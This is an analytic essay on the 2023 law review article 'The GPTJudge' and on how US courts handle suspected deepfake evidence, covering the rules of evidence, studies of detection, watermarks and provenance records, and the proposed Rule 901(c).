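# "The GPTJudge: Justice in a Generative AI World" by Grossman, Grimm, Brown and Xu

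## What the article is and the rules of evidence it relies on

*The GPTJudge: Justice in a Generative AI World* is a 2023 law review article about how judges should treat evidence that generative AI made or may have made. Generative AI systems train on existing material and produce new text, images, audio or video. Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm, Daniel Brown and Molly Xu wrote the article for working trial judges and address the reader as one. They worry most about deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered media that pass for genuine records of a person or event. They argue that judges can deal with deepfakes under the existing US rules of evidence if they follow a three-step procedure before trial.

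Grossman and Brown are professors of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. Grossman is also a lawyer and teaches at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto. Grimm was a federal trial judge in Maryland and, after retiring, directed the Bolch Judicial Institute at Duke Law School. Xu was an undergraduate at Waterloo and worked as a research assistant to Grossman and Brown. Grossman and Grimm had written *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (2021) with Gordon Cormack, and the new article takes much of its approach to machine output from that paper.

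The authors' copy carries the date 23 May 2023, just under six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. EDRM, an organisation for people who handle electronic evidence, put Grossman and colleagues' preprint online in June, and the *Duke Law & Technology Review* posted the final version on 1 December. They wrote fast. Many footnotes cite news stories from that spring, and one Supreme Court decision they discuss was five days old on 23 May.

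### Four invented cases

The article opens with four lawsuits, each of which lands on the reader's desk.

Keisha, a student at Georgetown University, wrote her honours thesis with ChatGPT. The university failed her for cheating and also disciplined her because the thesis attributed fabricated material to a real source. ChatGPT had produced the material, and she had not checked it. She sues, pointing out that the rules forbade help from another person but did not mention software, and that a friend uses Grammarly without being punished. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's help differs from a spellchecker's, and whether it was unfair or discriminatory to punish only one.

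Sam, a freelance artist, recognises from the remnants of a blurred logo that an AI-generated drawing in a TikTok video is based on his sketch. He and other artists sue the companies that built the models, those that gathered the data, the app's developer and the person who posted the video. The questions are whether training on artists' work without permission is "fair use", the exception in US copyright law for some unlicensed uses, and which defendants are liable if it is not.

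Barb and Henry, both in their eighties, get a voicemail in their grandson Adam's voice saying he is in jail and needs $12,000. An administrator at their nursing home helps them transfer the money. A scammer had cloned Adam's voice from his YouTube videos on beermaking. The couple sue the home and the bank for negligence, and the home wants the voicemail admitted as evidence. Barb and Henry object that it would prejudice the case against them, and that a forensic expert would push their costs above anything they could recover.

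Maria, an undocumented immigrant in the Bronx, asks a search engine's chatbot about her sick baby. It suggests aspirin and predicts that the baby will be fine by morning. The delay in treatment leaves the child with a lasting disability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Maria's lawyer argues that this protection does not cover an answer the company's own system generated. The company responds that it gave a disclaimer and that others wrote the training data.

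Only Barb and Henry's case is mainly about evidence, though most of the article's practical advice is about evidence. The other three cases are about what the law itself should be, and for those the article offers judges little beyond a warning that such cases are coming.

### The technology as it stood in 2023

Grossman and colleagues explain generative AI through two inventions. In a generative adversarial network, introduced in 2014, one neural network generates images or sounds and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each network improves against the other, so the generated material becomes harder to detect. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a network design that can be trained in parallel on unlabelled text. This made much larger language models practical, including OpenAI's GPT series. OpenAI then used human feedback to steer its models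 away from false or offensive answers.

VALL-E is the most striking item for courts. It could read any text aloud in a person's voice from a three-second recording of their speech, while earlier systems had needed clean studio recordings. Grossman, Grimm, Brown and Xu judged the result indistinguishable by ear from the real speaker.

"The GPTJudge" gives equally concrete examples of failures. ChatGPT might insist that a kilogram of iron outweighs a kilogram of feathers, or cite publications that do not exist. False statements and invented sources that a model presents as fact are usually called hallucinations. Grossman, Grimm, Brown and Xu also had the image generator DALL-E 2 draw "admissible evidence" and "inadmissible evidence", plain and in the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso, and printed the results to show how meaningless its pictures could be.

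"The GPTJudge" holds up reasonably well as a primer for judges, except that it never explains diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, both named in the article, are diffusion models. The article describes DALL-E 2 as a model that uses GPT-3, so a reader would think that adversarial networks produced most fake images of the time. Media generation has advanced a lot since then, and by 2025 Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 could turn a written prompt into a short video with matching speech and sound.

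### Copyright and trademark

The article briefly discusses intellectual property. The US Copyright Office protects only human work, as in the case of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book whose images came from the generator Midjourney. The Office let its creator keep copyright in the text and the arrangement but cancelled it for the images. Grossman and colleagues expected that line to blur as artists mixed AI output into their own work. They considered it undecided whether training AI on copyrighted work was fair use. Their trademark example was Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, whose generated pictures sometimes carried a "Getty" watermark.

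The human-author rule has survived. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine. Fair use still depends on the facts of each case. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. In September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool with material derived from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. The ruling is limited, though, because the judges stressed that Ross's product was not generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw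 Content Fight*.

### The rules of evidence, applied to a video of a fight

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in US federal courts, and the states have counterparts. The federal rules mostly do not apply to grand juries, sentencing or bail. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) contains the text as amended to December 2024. The U.S. Supreme Court has ordered an amendment to take effect on 1 December 2026, but it changes only Rule 801, on hearsay, and does not affect any rule the article relies on.

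Suppose Ana sues Ben for breaking her jaw outside a bar. She offers a phone video in which Ben throws the first punch. Ben says someone made the video with AI. Ana is the proponent, the party offering the evidence, and Ben is the opponent, the party she offers it against.

The first requirement is relevance, which is easy to meet. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The video meets this test because it bears on who struck first, which matters to the case.

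Ana must also authenticate the video by showing that it is what she claims it is. Rule 901 sets a low standard for this, called the sufficiency standard. She needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the video genuine, even if the judge would not. The rule gives examples of evidence she could use. Her friend can testify that she stood on the pavement and filmed the fight. Ana can show that the bar's sign and the clothes in the video match what other witnesses describe. Someone who knows Ben's voice can identify it on the soundtrack.

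Voice cloning makes this last method much less reliable. Under Rule 901, anyone who has heard a speaker before, in circumstances that connect the voice to that person, can identify the voice. Barb and Henry could have identified their grandson's voice in good faith in a message he never recorded.

Their lawsuit also shows how much depends on what the proponent claims the evidence is. The nursing home would presumably offer the voicemail as the fake that deceived everybody, and should have little trouble proving that it is that message. The voicemail would then be acknowledged AI-generated evidence, which means that the party offering it says AI made or altered it. If Ben is right, Ana's video is unacknowledged AI-generated evidence, because it is AI's work offered as genuine. None of the four invented cases centres on that kind of dispute, although it is the kind Grossman and her co-authors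 fear most.

Rule 902 lists items that need no outside proof of authenticity, such as newspapers and certified public records. It also covers data copied from a device, if a qualified person certifies the copy. Ana could use the certification to show that the file in court matches the file on her friend's phone, but not to show how the file got onto the phone.

Rule 104 divides decisions about evidence between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, and where the preponderance standard applies, the proponent must persuade the judge that the necessary facts are more likely than not true. Rule 104(b) covers evidence that is relevant only if another fact is true. The judge decides whether a reasonable jury could find that fact, and if so, the jury decides whether it is true. Authenticity normally falls under Rule 104(b), since a video of a fight is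 evidence about Ben only if the fight in it happened.

The difference can determine what jurors see. Suppose the judge thinks the video is probably fake, but Ana's friend swears that she filmed it. A reasonable jury could believe the friend, so under 104(b) the jurors watch the video and decide for themselves. If Ana had to convince the judge first, they would never see it. The drafters of the rule feared that judges who settled all such questions alone would take over much of the jury's work. Grossman and colleagues quote that reasoning, yet in places they write as though Rule 901 required proof that an item is more likely than not authentic, which is more than its text requires.

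A judge who is uneasy about the video can also use Rule 403, which allows a court to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of misleading the jury, substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. Unfair prejudice is the risk that jurors decide on an improper basis. For example, if the video also showed Ben kicking a dog, they might rule against him for that. "The GPTJudge" describes a different risk, that jurors who have watched a convincing fake cannot put it out of their heads even after they conclude that it is fake. The article relies heavily on Rule 403. But the word "substantially" makes the rule favor admitting evidence, so suspicion alone should not be enough to keep Ana's video out.

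Ben will probably want an expert, such as an analyst whose software labels the video as AI-made. Rule 702 then requires Ben to show the judge that, more likely than not, the analyst's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the analyst has applied those methods reliably to this video. The judge's task of deciding what the jury may see or hear is called gatekeeping. The Supreme Court gave trial judges that role for scientific testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and extended it to all expert testimony six years later.

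The notes to *Rule 702* in the U.S. Code (2023) set out the five *Daubert* factors. For Ben's analyst they come to this:

- Has anyone tested the software, for instance on videos already known to be real or fake?
- Has the method gone through peer review and publication?
- How often does it err, or how often might it?
- Do standards control how analysts use it?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

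The list is not exhaustive, and no single factor is decisive. According to the same notes, written in 2000, courts rarely rejected experts after *Daubert*.

Grossman and colleagues also distinguish validity from reliability, though the rules use "reliable" for both. A method is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it does so consistently in similar circumstances. For example, software for detecting fakes is not valid if it flags videos as fake because they are heavily compressed, and it is not reliable if it detects a fake one day but misses a near-identical one the next.

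When Grossman and her coauthors wrote the article, the wording of Rule 702 that puts the burden on the expert's side was still a pending amendment, which took effect on 1 December 2023. According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* in the journal *Judicature*, the change was meant partly to stop some lower courts from treating flaws in an expert's method as something for the jury to weigh. It was also meant to bar experts from claiming more than their method supports, such as a "zero rate of error".

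As written, Rule 702 regulates witnesses, but "The GPTJudge" would have judges also apply the *Daubert* factors to the disputed item itself. That works well enough for acknowledged AI output. If Ana offered a version of the video that AI had sharpened, an expert could test the sharpening software and count its mistakes. The factors work much less well for a video of unknown origin. Ana says that a phone camera made it and Ben says that a generator did. Until that is settled, there is no agreed process to test, and the factors can screen only the experts and their detection tools.

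## Faked recordings, real recordings called fake, and what people can detect

Grossman and colleagues fear that jurors may believe a fake recording, or may disbelieve a genuine one because they know how easily someone could have faked it. In Ana's case against Ben, jurors who made the first mistake would hold Ben liable for a punch he never threw. If they made the second, they would distrust a real video of the punch that broke Ana's jaw. Warning jurors about deepfakes to prevent the first mistake can encourage the second, since jurors who hear a lot about deepfakes will doubt real videos too.

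### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the second danger the liar's dividend. A liar benefits when people know that fakes are easy to make, because he can then dismiss genuine evidence as fake. They had public life in mind as much as trials, for instance a politician who disowns a damaging tape. They pointed out that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes.

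Rebecca Delfino of Loyola Law School applied the idea to trials in *Deepfakes on Trial* (2023), where she wrote of a "deepfake defense". The tactic suits criminal defendants especially well because they do not have to prove that a video is fake. A reasonable doubt about it may be enough for an acquittal.

"The GPTJudge" gives two examples. In the first, the family of a driver who died in a Tesla wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about his claims for the company's self-driving technology, including some he made on stage at a 2016 conference. Tesla's lawyers argued that someone could have altered the video of the conference, which had been on YouTube for seven years. The California judge rejected this argument in April 2023, saying it would let any famous person disown public statements, and tentatively ordered Musk to testify.

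The second example comes from the prosecutions over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two defendants suggested that AI could have created or altered videos showing them there. According to Grossman and her co-authors, the courts had no patience with the argument in either example. That oversimplifies the case of at least one defendant, Guy Reffitt. Audrey Mitchell, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, describes how his lawyer asked an FBI agent whether AI might have manipulated the video. The prosecution objected, and the lawyer could offer nothing to support the theory, but the judge allowed the questions anyway. The jury still convicted Reffitt.

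Judges have ways to stop lawyers from calling real evidence fake without any basis. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, discusses two of them in a draft note on deepfakes. One is Rule 403. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court approved a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. The other is a judge's power over what lawyers say to the jury. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), defence counsel told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won, but the judge set the judgment aside. Nobody can know whether the accusation decided the verdict, but the plaintiff had to go through a trial and a post-trial challenge to undo it.

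The tactic can also work without persuading any jurors. In another trial Mitchell describes, the court would not let prosecutors zoom in on a video because they had no expert ready.

### Can people tell?

Grossman and her co-authors cite several pieces of research to support their worry about juries. The three that stand out differ a lot in quality.

The best study of what people can detect is *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid. They showed 315 people faces, some real and some made by a generative adversarial network, and asked which were which. The participants were right 48% of the time, about the same as chance. A second group, which received training and feedback after each answer, was right only 59% of the time. A third group rated the faces for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale and gave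 the synthetic ones a slightly higher average, 4.82 against 4.48. The faces were still images shown without any story, so the study provides little evidence about how people would judge a video that a witness vouches for.

The second is an experiment by Kimberly Wade and colleagues, *Can Fabricated Evidence Induce False Eyewitness Testimony?* (2010). Sixty students each did a computerised gambling task beside another person. The researchers later falsely claimed that this person had cheated, and asked the students to sign a statement if they had seen it happen. "The GPTJudge" reports that all sixty watched a doctored video of the cheating and that nearly half were then willing to testify. In fact, only a third of the students watched the video, and nearly half of those signed. Among students who were only told that a video existed, or who heard nothing about one, about a tenth or fewer signed.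 The video's effect was large, but the result is based on only about twenty people who saw it.

Wade's students had no reason to suspect the video, so the experiment also doesn't support the claim for which Grossman and colleagues cite it, that recordings distort people's memories even when people know the recordings might be fake. And the students were witnesses, whereas jurors have no memory of the event to distort. The study is better evidence about Ana's friend, who might watch a doctored version of her own footage and come to remember the fight that way.

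The third item is the claim that jurors who hear testimony with video are "650% more likely to retain the information". Grossman and her co-authors took it from Delfino, who took it from earlier writing, and their article gives no sample or method. It probably goes back to a figure that trial-advocacy guides have repeated for decades and credit to a "Weiss-McGrath" report, that after three days people remember 10% of what they only heard and 65% of what they both heard and saw. The second number is 6.5 times the first, which makes it 550% more, not 650%. The claim is also about memory rather than belief, and a juror can remember a video perfectly and still think it is fake. For these reasons, judges should give the figure no weight.

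A November 2026 study provides much stronger evidence on detection. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, they did slightly but significantly worse than chance, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. The researchers' summary appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

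Participants too readily accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine, and too readily rejected genuine video and text as fake. Both of the dangers in "The GPTJudge" appear in this experiment. Barb and Henry, who believed a cloned voice, made the typical mistake with audio. With video, which Grossman and her co-authors call "particularly scary", the typical mistake was to disbelieve genuine recordings. These results suggest that jurors judging by eye are a greater risk to Ana than to Ben.

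Legal training did not make participants better at telling real from fake. Their confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy, and they were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. This is a problem for any procedure in which a judge decides whether a disputed item is real just by watching it.

The study used only 28 items across four media, an average of seven each, so a few unusually good fakes or odd-looking real clips could greatly change the score for a medium. The scores below chance may be a result of this, since people who can't tell real from fake should score 50%. Classifying isolated clips is also harder than deciding a case, where jurors hear who made a recording, when, and with what device.

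### Software detectors and the "permanent deadlock"

Grossman and colleagues did not think software could identify AI-generated material when people cannot, and cited OpenAI's own tool for recognising AI-written text as evidence. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the tool labelled 26% of the AI-written ones "likely AI-written" and wrongly gave the same label to 9% of the human-written ones.

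The reliability of such a label depends on how common AI text is among the documents tested. Suppose a court receives 1,000 documents and AI wrote half of them. The tool flags 130 of the 500 AI texts and 45 of the 500 human ones, so the probability that a flagged document is AI-written is 130 in 175, or about 74%. If AI wrote only a tenth of the documents, the tool flags 26 of the 100 AI texts and 81 of the 900 human ones. The probability falls to 26 in 107, or about 24%, which means that humans wrote most of the flagged documents.

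The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence. In the first case, 45% of the unflagged documents are still AI-written, only slightly below the 50% the court started with. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Newer detectors may be far more accurate, but the same calculation applies to them, and no one knows one of its inputs, the share of disputed recordings that are fake.

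Grossman and her co-authors went further and called the contest between fakers and detectors "a permanent deadlock". They reasoned that generative adversarial networks train a generator against a detector, so a better detector can also be used to train a better generator.

This explanation is outdated. Diffusion models and language models can be trained without a detector as an opponent, so a new detector does not automatically improve them. A forger can still exploit a detector by generating many versions and submitting one that passes, or by training a model to evade it. But that takes effort and access to the detector, and a forensic laboratory can keep its tools private.

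The pessimistic conclusion about detection has held up better than the reason given for it. A forger needs to get only one file past a detector, and can use a generator that the detector's makers have never seen. On 15 October 2026 the Advisory Committee heard a panel of experts in Boston. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media, and that producing it takes little time or money.

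Anderson's statement is a forecast from a company that makes the generators. Both speakers also work on labelling AI media, which becomes more important if detection fails. The panel also included independent specialists, such as Farid, V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University and James Horan of the US standards agency NIST, but the press coverage concentrated on the companies' warning, which shouldn't be taken as the agreed view of the field.

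### Watermarks and records of origin

Labelling does not depend on finding visible flaws. The two main methods are watermarks and provenance records. A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator puts into its output. Techdirt explained in August 2026 that a company can watermark text by making its model slightly more likely to choose certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern that software can find later. Anthropic and Google both mark text this way. A provenance record is information attached to a file about where it came from and who edited it. The main standard, C2PA, protects the record with a digital signature that makes later tampering detectable.

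California's AI Transparency Act now requires AI providers to embed such marks in generated images, video and audio, according to Knutsson's *California law puts digital fingerprints on AI fakes* (2026).

A watermark is much more useful to a court when it is present than when it is missing. If an examiner finds a generator's watermark in Ana's video, Ben has strong evidence of fabrication. Finding none helps Ana very little, because a forger can pick a tool that adds no watermark or try to remove it. Provenance records, by contrast, help show that a recording is real. A signed record from the friend's phone would help Ana a lot, but many real recordings have none, and an ordinary screenshot or upload can remove one. If jurors come to expect a record, a lawyer could use its absence to argue that a real video is fake.

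Anderson told the committee that each company runs its own watermarking system, so nobody can check a file against all of them at once. He  said the systems will improve but never become completely reliable. Brinsa concludes that courts will depend increasingly on a file's history, which often belongs to a company or to one of the parties. That seems right, and it is close to what good lawyers already did when they asked who made a recording and where the file had been since.

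### How often courts meet the problem

Grossman and colleagues warned judges that these disputes would arrive "much sooner than you think". In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked trial-level federal judges whether any litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The Advisory Committee published the results. Of the judges asked, 931 (45%) responded. Only 15 of them had seen such a challenge, and ten of those had seen just one in 2024 and 2025. Most of the challenges came in civil cases.

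Only four of the judges gave enough detail for the researchers to find the case. One dispute was about a zoomed-in clip, and in another the challenger's expert report came too late. None of the four cases produced a reasoned ruling on whether AI had made a recording. Five of the 15 judges (33%) who had seen a challenge wanted to amend the rules, compared with 55% of those who had never seen one.

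The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned, and it left out state courts, which handle most American litigation. Brinsa reports that a Virginia judge has described family cases as a hotbed of fabricated images. The survey also did not establish how many of the challenged items were fakes and how many were genuine recordings falsely called fake, so it cannot measure the liar's dividend.

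One response describes a case that a count of challenges could miss. In Texas, an informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explanation. The fabrication was revealed in open court only in January 2026, when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. The case shows that a fabricated recording can lead to an indictment without any court ruling on whether it is real, though nobody has shown that generative AI made this material.

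In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs represented themselves and submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the flat voice, blurred face and repeating expressions, found that the video was a deepfake, and dismissed the lawsuit. The fake was crude, so we can't infer much from the case about how well a judge would detect a good one.

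### A video that announced it was artificial

An Arizona case raises a different question, whether AI media can sway a court that knows it is AI-generated. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At sentencing, Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the likeness began by saying that AI had recreated it from Pelkey's picture and voice. It spoke of forgiveness and called the video "a true representation" of who he was. The judge imposed ten and a half years, one year more than prosecutors had requested.

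On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the judge had relied on the video, which was not reliable. The court found that the video had unfairly affected the sentence, according to KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026). Nobody can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a grieving family, and the sister might have moved the judge as much by reading the same words aloud. Still, the likeness voiced opinions the man had never expressed, and an experienced judge gave them weight although he knew from the video itself that it was AI-generated. Grossman and colleagues doubted that jurors could disregard a deepfake once they learned it was fake, and this ruling supports that doubt better than the 650% figure does.

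## The three-step procedure for disputed evidence and the debate over a new rule

Grossman and colleagues did not want judges to wait for new rules of evidence. Amending the federal rules takes years, and generative AI was changing within months. Most of the rules give general guidance for every kind of case, and under Rule 102 courts should apply them to promote "the development of evidence law". Delfino had proposed that juries no longer decide whether digital and audiovisual evidence is genuine. Grossman and colleagues rejected this as too big a departure from the current system and too slow to help with cases that arose in the meantime.

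Grossman, Grimm, Brown and Xu were right that rulemaking is slow. The Advisory Committee began studying AI in 2023, and even a draft rule published in the summer of 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028. But slowness is a better argument against rules that define a technology than against a rule about who must prove what, because the second kind need not change each time AI generators improve.

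### The three steps

The judge first uses the scheduling order, the timetable for the case, to set a date by which any party planning to use evidence that is, or could be, AI-generated must tell the court and the other side. By a second date, the opponent must say whether she will challenge the evidence and whether she wants discovery, meaning access to the other side's files, devices and information. If the party offering the evidence resists discovery, the judge holds a hearing and decides what that party must hand over, with a protective order if trade secrets are at stake. The scheduling order also sets dates for finishing discovery and for written arguments about exclusion.

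Ana would disclose nothing by the first date, because she says her video was recorded on a phone. Grossman and colleagues therefore describe a slightly different procedure for evidence that its proponent calls genuine. Ana must still list the video among her exhibits, and Ben can get a copy through ordinary discovery. If he thinks it is fake, he asks for a conference with the judge and requests what he needs to prove it, such as the friend's phone. The case then follows the same timetable.

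The second step is a hearing well before trial, because the ruling may decide whether there is a trial. Ana must show that the video is relevant and authentic, Ben can challenge it, and Ana can respond. Both then address how much the video would unfairly harm Ben if it were fake.

In the last step, the judge rules on relevance, authenticity and prejudice, using the *Daubert* factors to assess validity and reliability. The authors warn that "a mere preponderance may very well be insufficient" if the evidence could be highly prejudicial.

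The procedure has no minimum requirement for a challenge, so Ben could trigger it just by saying "deepfake". That can be expensive for the side with genuine evidence. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules discusses, a man suing a casino claimed that someone had inserted deepfake speech into footage of his encounter with security staff. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video. In response, the police submitted a sworn declaration and the casino submitted a forensic analyst's report. The judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

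### Why the judge should decide first

The paper's central argument concerns disputes in which a reasonable jury could find Ana's video either genuine or fake. Rule 104(b) leaves that question to the jury, and jurors who decide the video is fake must disregard it. Grossman and colleagues doubt that jurors can disregard a video they have already seen. The paper proposes that the judge apply Rule 403 before the jury sees it. The judge would hear both sides' evidence about authenticity, consider how unfairly the video would harm the opponent, and exclude it if the risk is too great.

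The authors consider the danger much smaller if other admissible evidence supports the recording, and great if the recording is the only proof of a fact that decides the case.

An example that builds on the article's case of Barb and Henry shows how this works. Suppose that the nursing home offers the voicemail only as the message that the couple received, to show that the voice was so convincing that its administrator acted reasonably. The home has to prove that this is the recording from the couple's phone, and the administrator who listened to it can testify to that. The fake voice does not make the recording inauthentic, because nobody claims that Adam is speaking. Nor do the jurors have to disregard a voice they had taken for real, since both sides tell them from the start that AI made it. The couple's complaint about the cost of an expert is also much weaker, because nobody needs an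 expert to prove an agreed fact. All this would change if the home argued that Adam really made the call, because it would then have to authenticate the voicemail as his own words.

In the second example, Dana says that her manager, Luis, fired her because she was pregnant. Her only proof of his motive is a voicemail in which he appears to say so. Luis says that someone cloned his voice. Dana and a colleague recognise the voice, which is enough to authenticate the message under Rule 901, but the experts disagree about whether it is genuine. Under Rule 104(b) alone, the jury would hear the message. Under the article's procedure, the judge would probably exclude it because it could decide the whole case even if it were fake, and Dana would then lose for lack of proof.

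Now suppose Dana also has the phone company's record of a call from Luis's number at the right time, and a text in which he complained to another manager about the cost of her maternity leave. The call record makes it more likely that the voicemail is real. The text gives the jury a separate reason to believe Dana, so a mistake about the voicemail would matter less. The judge would probably let the jury hear the voicemail.

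Suppose nothing corroborates the voicemail, the judge thinks it is 60% likely to be real, Dana's claim is true if and only if it is real, and the jury will believe whatever it hears. If the judge admits the voicemail, Dana wins, which is wrong 40% of the time. If the judge excludes it, she loses, which is wrong 60% of the time. So even if jurors believe every fake, excluding evidence that is probably genuine leads to more wrong verdicts than admitting it. Demanding more than a preponderance makes sense only if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as when prosecutors offer a recording that could convict an innocent person. The three steps are the same for civil and criminal cases, which I think is a mistake.

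### Do the existing rules allow this?

At the hearing, the proponent must prove authenticity by at least a preponderance of the evidence, well above Rule 901's sufficiency standard. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also discusses, the defendant called a recorded phone conversation a deepfake. The federal judge held a hearing and found the recording authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice had identified it.

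Rule 403 cannot easily fill the gap. It already favours admission, and courts usually measure the value of evidence on the assumption that the jury will believe it. In *Ballou v. Henri Studios* (1981), a federal appeals court held that a judge could not use Rule 403 to exclude a blood-alcohol test because the judge did not find it credible. Corroboration also usually weighs towards exclusion under the rule, whose drafters thought that other available proof could be a reason to exclude risky evidence, since the party can manage without it. Grossman and colleagues treat corroboration as a reason to admit. Their approach is sensible when the worry is fakery, but a judge who adopted it would be extending the law.

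Rule 702 helps even less, because it governs the analysts on each side and not a home video like Ana's.

The larger objection is that judges would take over a task that Rule 104(b) gives to jurors. The law professor Edward Cheng thinks jurors can keep that task. As fakes become common, he argues, people will stop trusting recordings on their own and will look at who vouches for them. Jurors also overrate eyewitnesses, and courts generally deal with that through cross-examination and experts instead of special rules. Daniel Capra of Fordham University, who drafts proposals as reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, replies that jurors would take a long time to adjust and that fakes would fool them in the meantime. He also sees no reason to let general distrust of video count equally against real and fake recordings.

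Capra expects judges to become better than jurors at these decisions because they see many cases. But legal training did not help people spot fakes in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's study. Judges' real advantage is that they can hear about a file's history before any juror sees the file. This advantage disappears in a trial without a jury, because the judge who excludes a recording has already watched it.

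Meanwhile, courts have adapted the existing rules, which are flexible enough to let judges act quickly but led to opposite results in two cases. In *Matter of M.S.* (2026), New York's highest court ruled by four votes to three that a family court should not have accepted videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority pointed to the technical skills of a person who had held the videos. It gave no weight to the match between the furniture on screen and the real room, since forgers can build fakes from real footage. The dissenters objected that nobody had produced evidence of fabrication. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa appeals court upheld the use of a video in a sexual abuse trial because the defendant offered only speculation that it was a deepfake.

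### Who pays for the experts

Grossman and colleagues admit that the hearings they propose will often need forensic experts, and that the justice system is already unaffordable. They foresee "a crisis for criminal defendants and public defenders", and more appeals from people who say their lawyers did not defend them properly. They suggest that the judge appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, or a technical adviser, if the parties' experts leave the judge unsure.

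A court-appointed expert gives the judge better information, but someone has to pay the expert. Under Rule 706, public funds cover the fee in a criminal case. In most civil cases the parties pay, in shares the judge sets. Barb and Henry's judge could make the nursing home pay the whole fee, but that option doesn't help when both sides are poor. The judge in *Mendones* wrote that she lacked the time, funding and technical expertise for a forensic analysis of the plaintiffs' other exhibits.

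Judges can settle some disputes without the expense of a hearing with experts. In *Mendones*, one video's metadata listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, but the plaintiffs' account could be true only if the camera was an iPhone 15 or newer. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute advise judges to ask where an item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone has altered it, and what else supports it. Judges should start with questions like these and hold a hearing with experts only if the answers leave a real doubt.

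### From the article to draft Rule 901(c)

Grimm and Grossman soon asked for a new rule after all. The Advisory Committee heard their proposal for a Rule 901(c) in April 2024, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. Under the proposal, an opponent would first have to show that an electronic item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The judge could then admit the item only if its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect. Grimm and Grossman also wanted a party who offers evidence it acknowledges is AI output to describe the training data and software, and to show that these had produced valid and reliable results in the case at hand.

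The balancing test is the weak part of this proposal. Once a judge has found that a recording is probably fake, the recording has little value as proof of what it shows, so the judge has little left to weigh.

Capra at first doubted that courts needed a new rule. In his earlier memos to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, he wrote that Rule 901(c) would be of little use because he had found no reported cases. In 2024 he also wrote that a bare claim that something might be a deepfake "has to be a nonevent". By April 2026 he had found several cases, including *Matter of M.S.*, and he made a strong case in his memo for publishing a rule.

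The committee's own draft has no balancing test. It appears in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) by Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York who chairs the committee. Under the draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "must present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If the party does so, the judge will exclude the item unless its proponent persuades the judge that it is probably genuine. The challenger must normally give notice before trial. If the judge admits the item, the challenger can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

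This works better in civil cases than the article's procedure. Luis could not force a hearing with an unsupported accusation. If he produced evidence of fabrication, a judge who thought Dana's voicemail was 60% likely to be real would still let the jury hear it.

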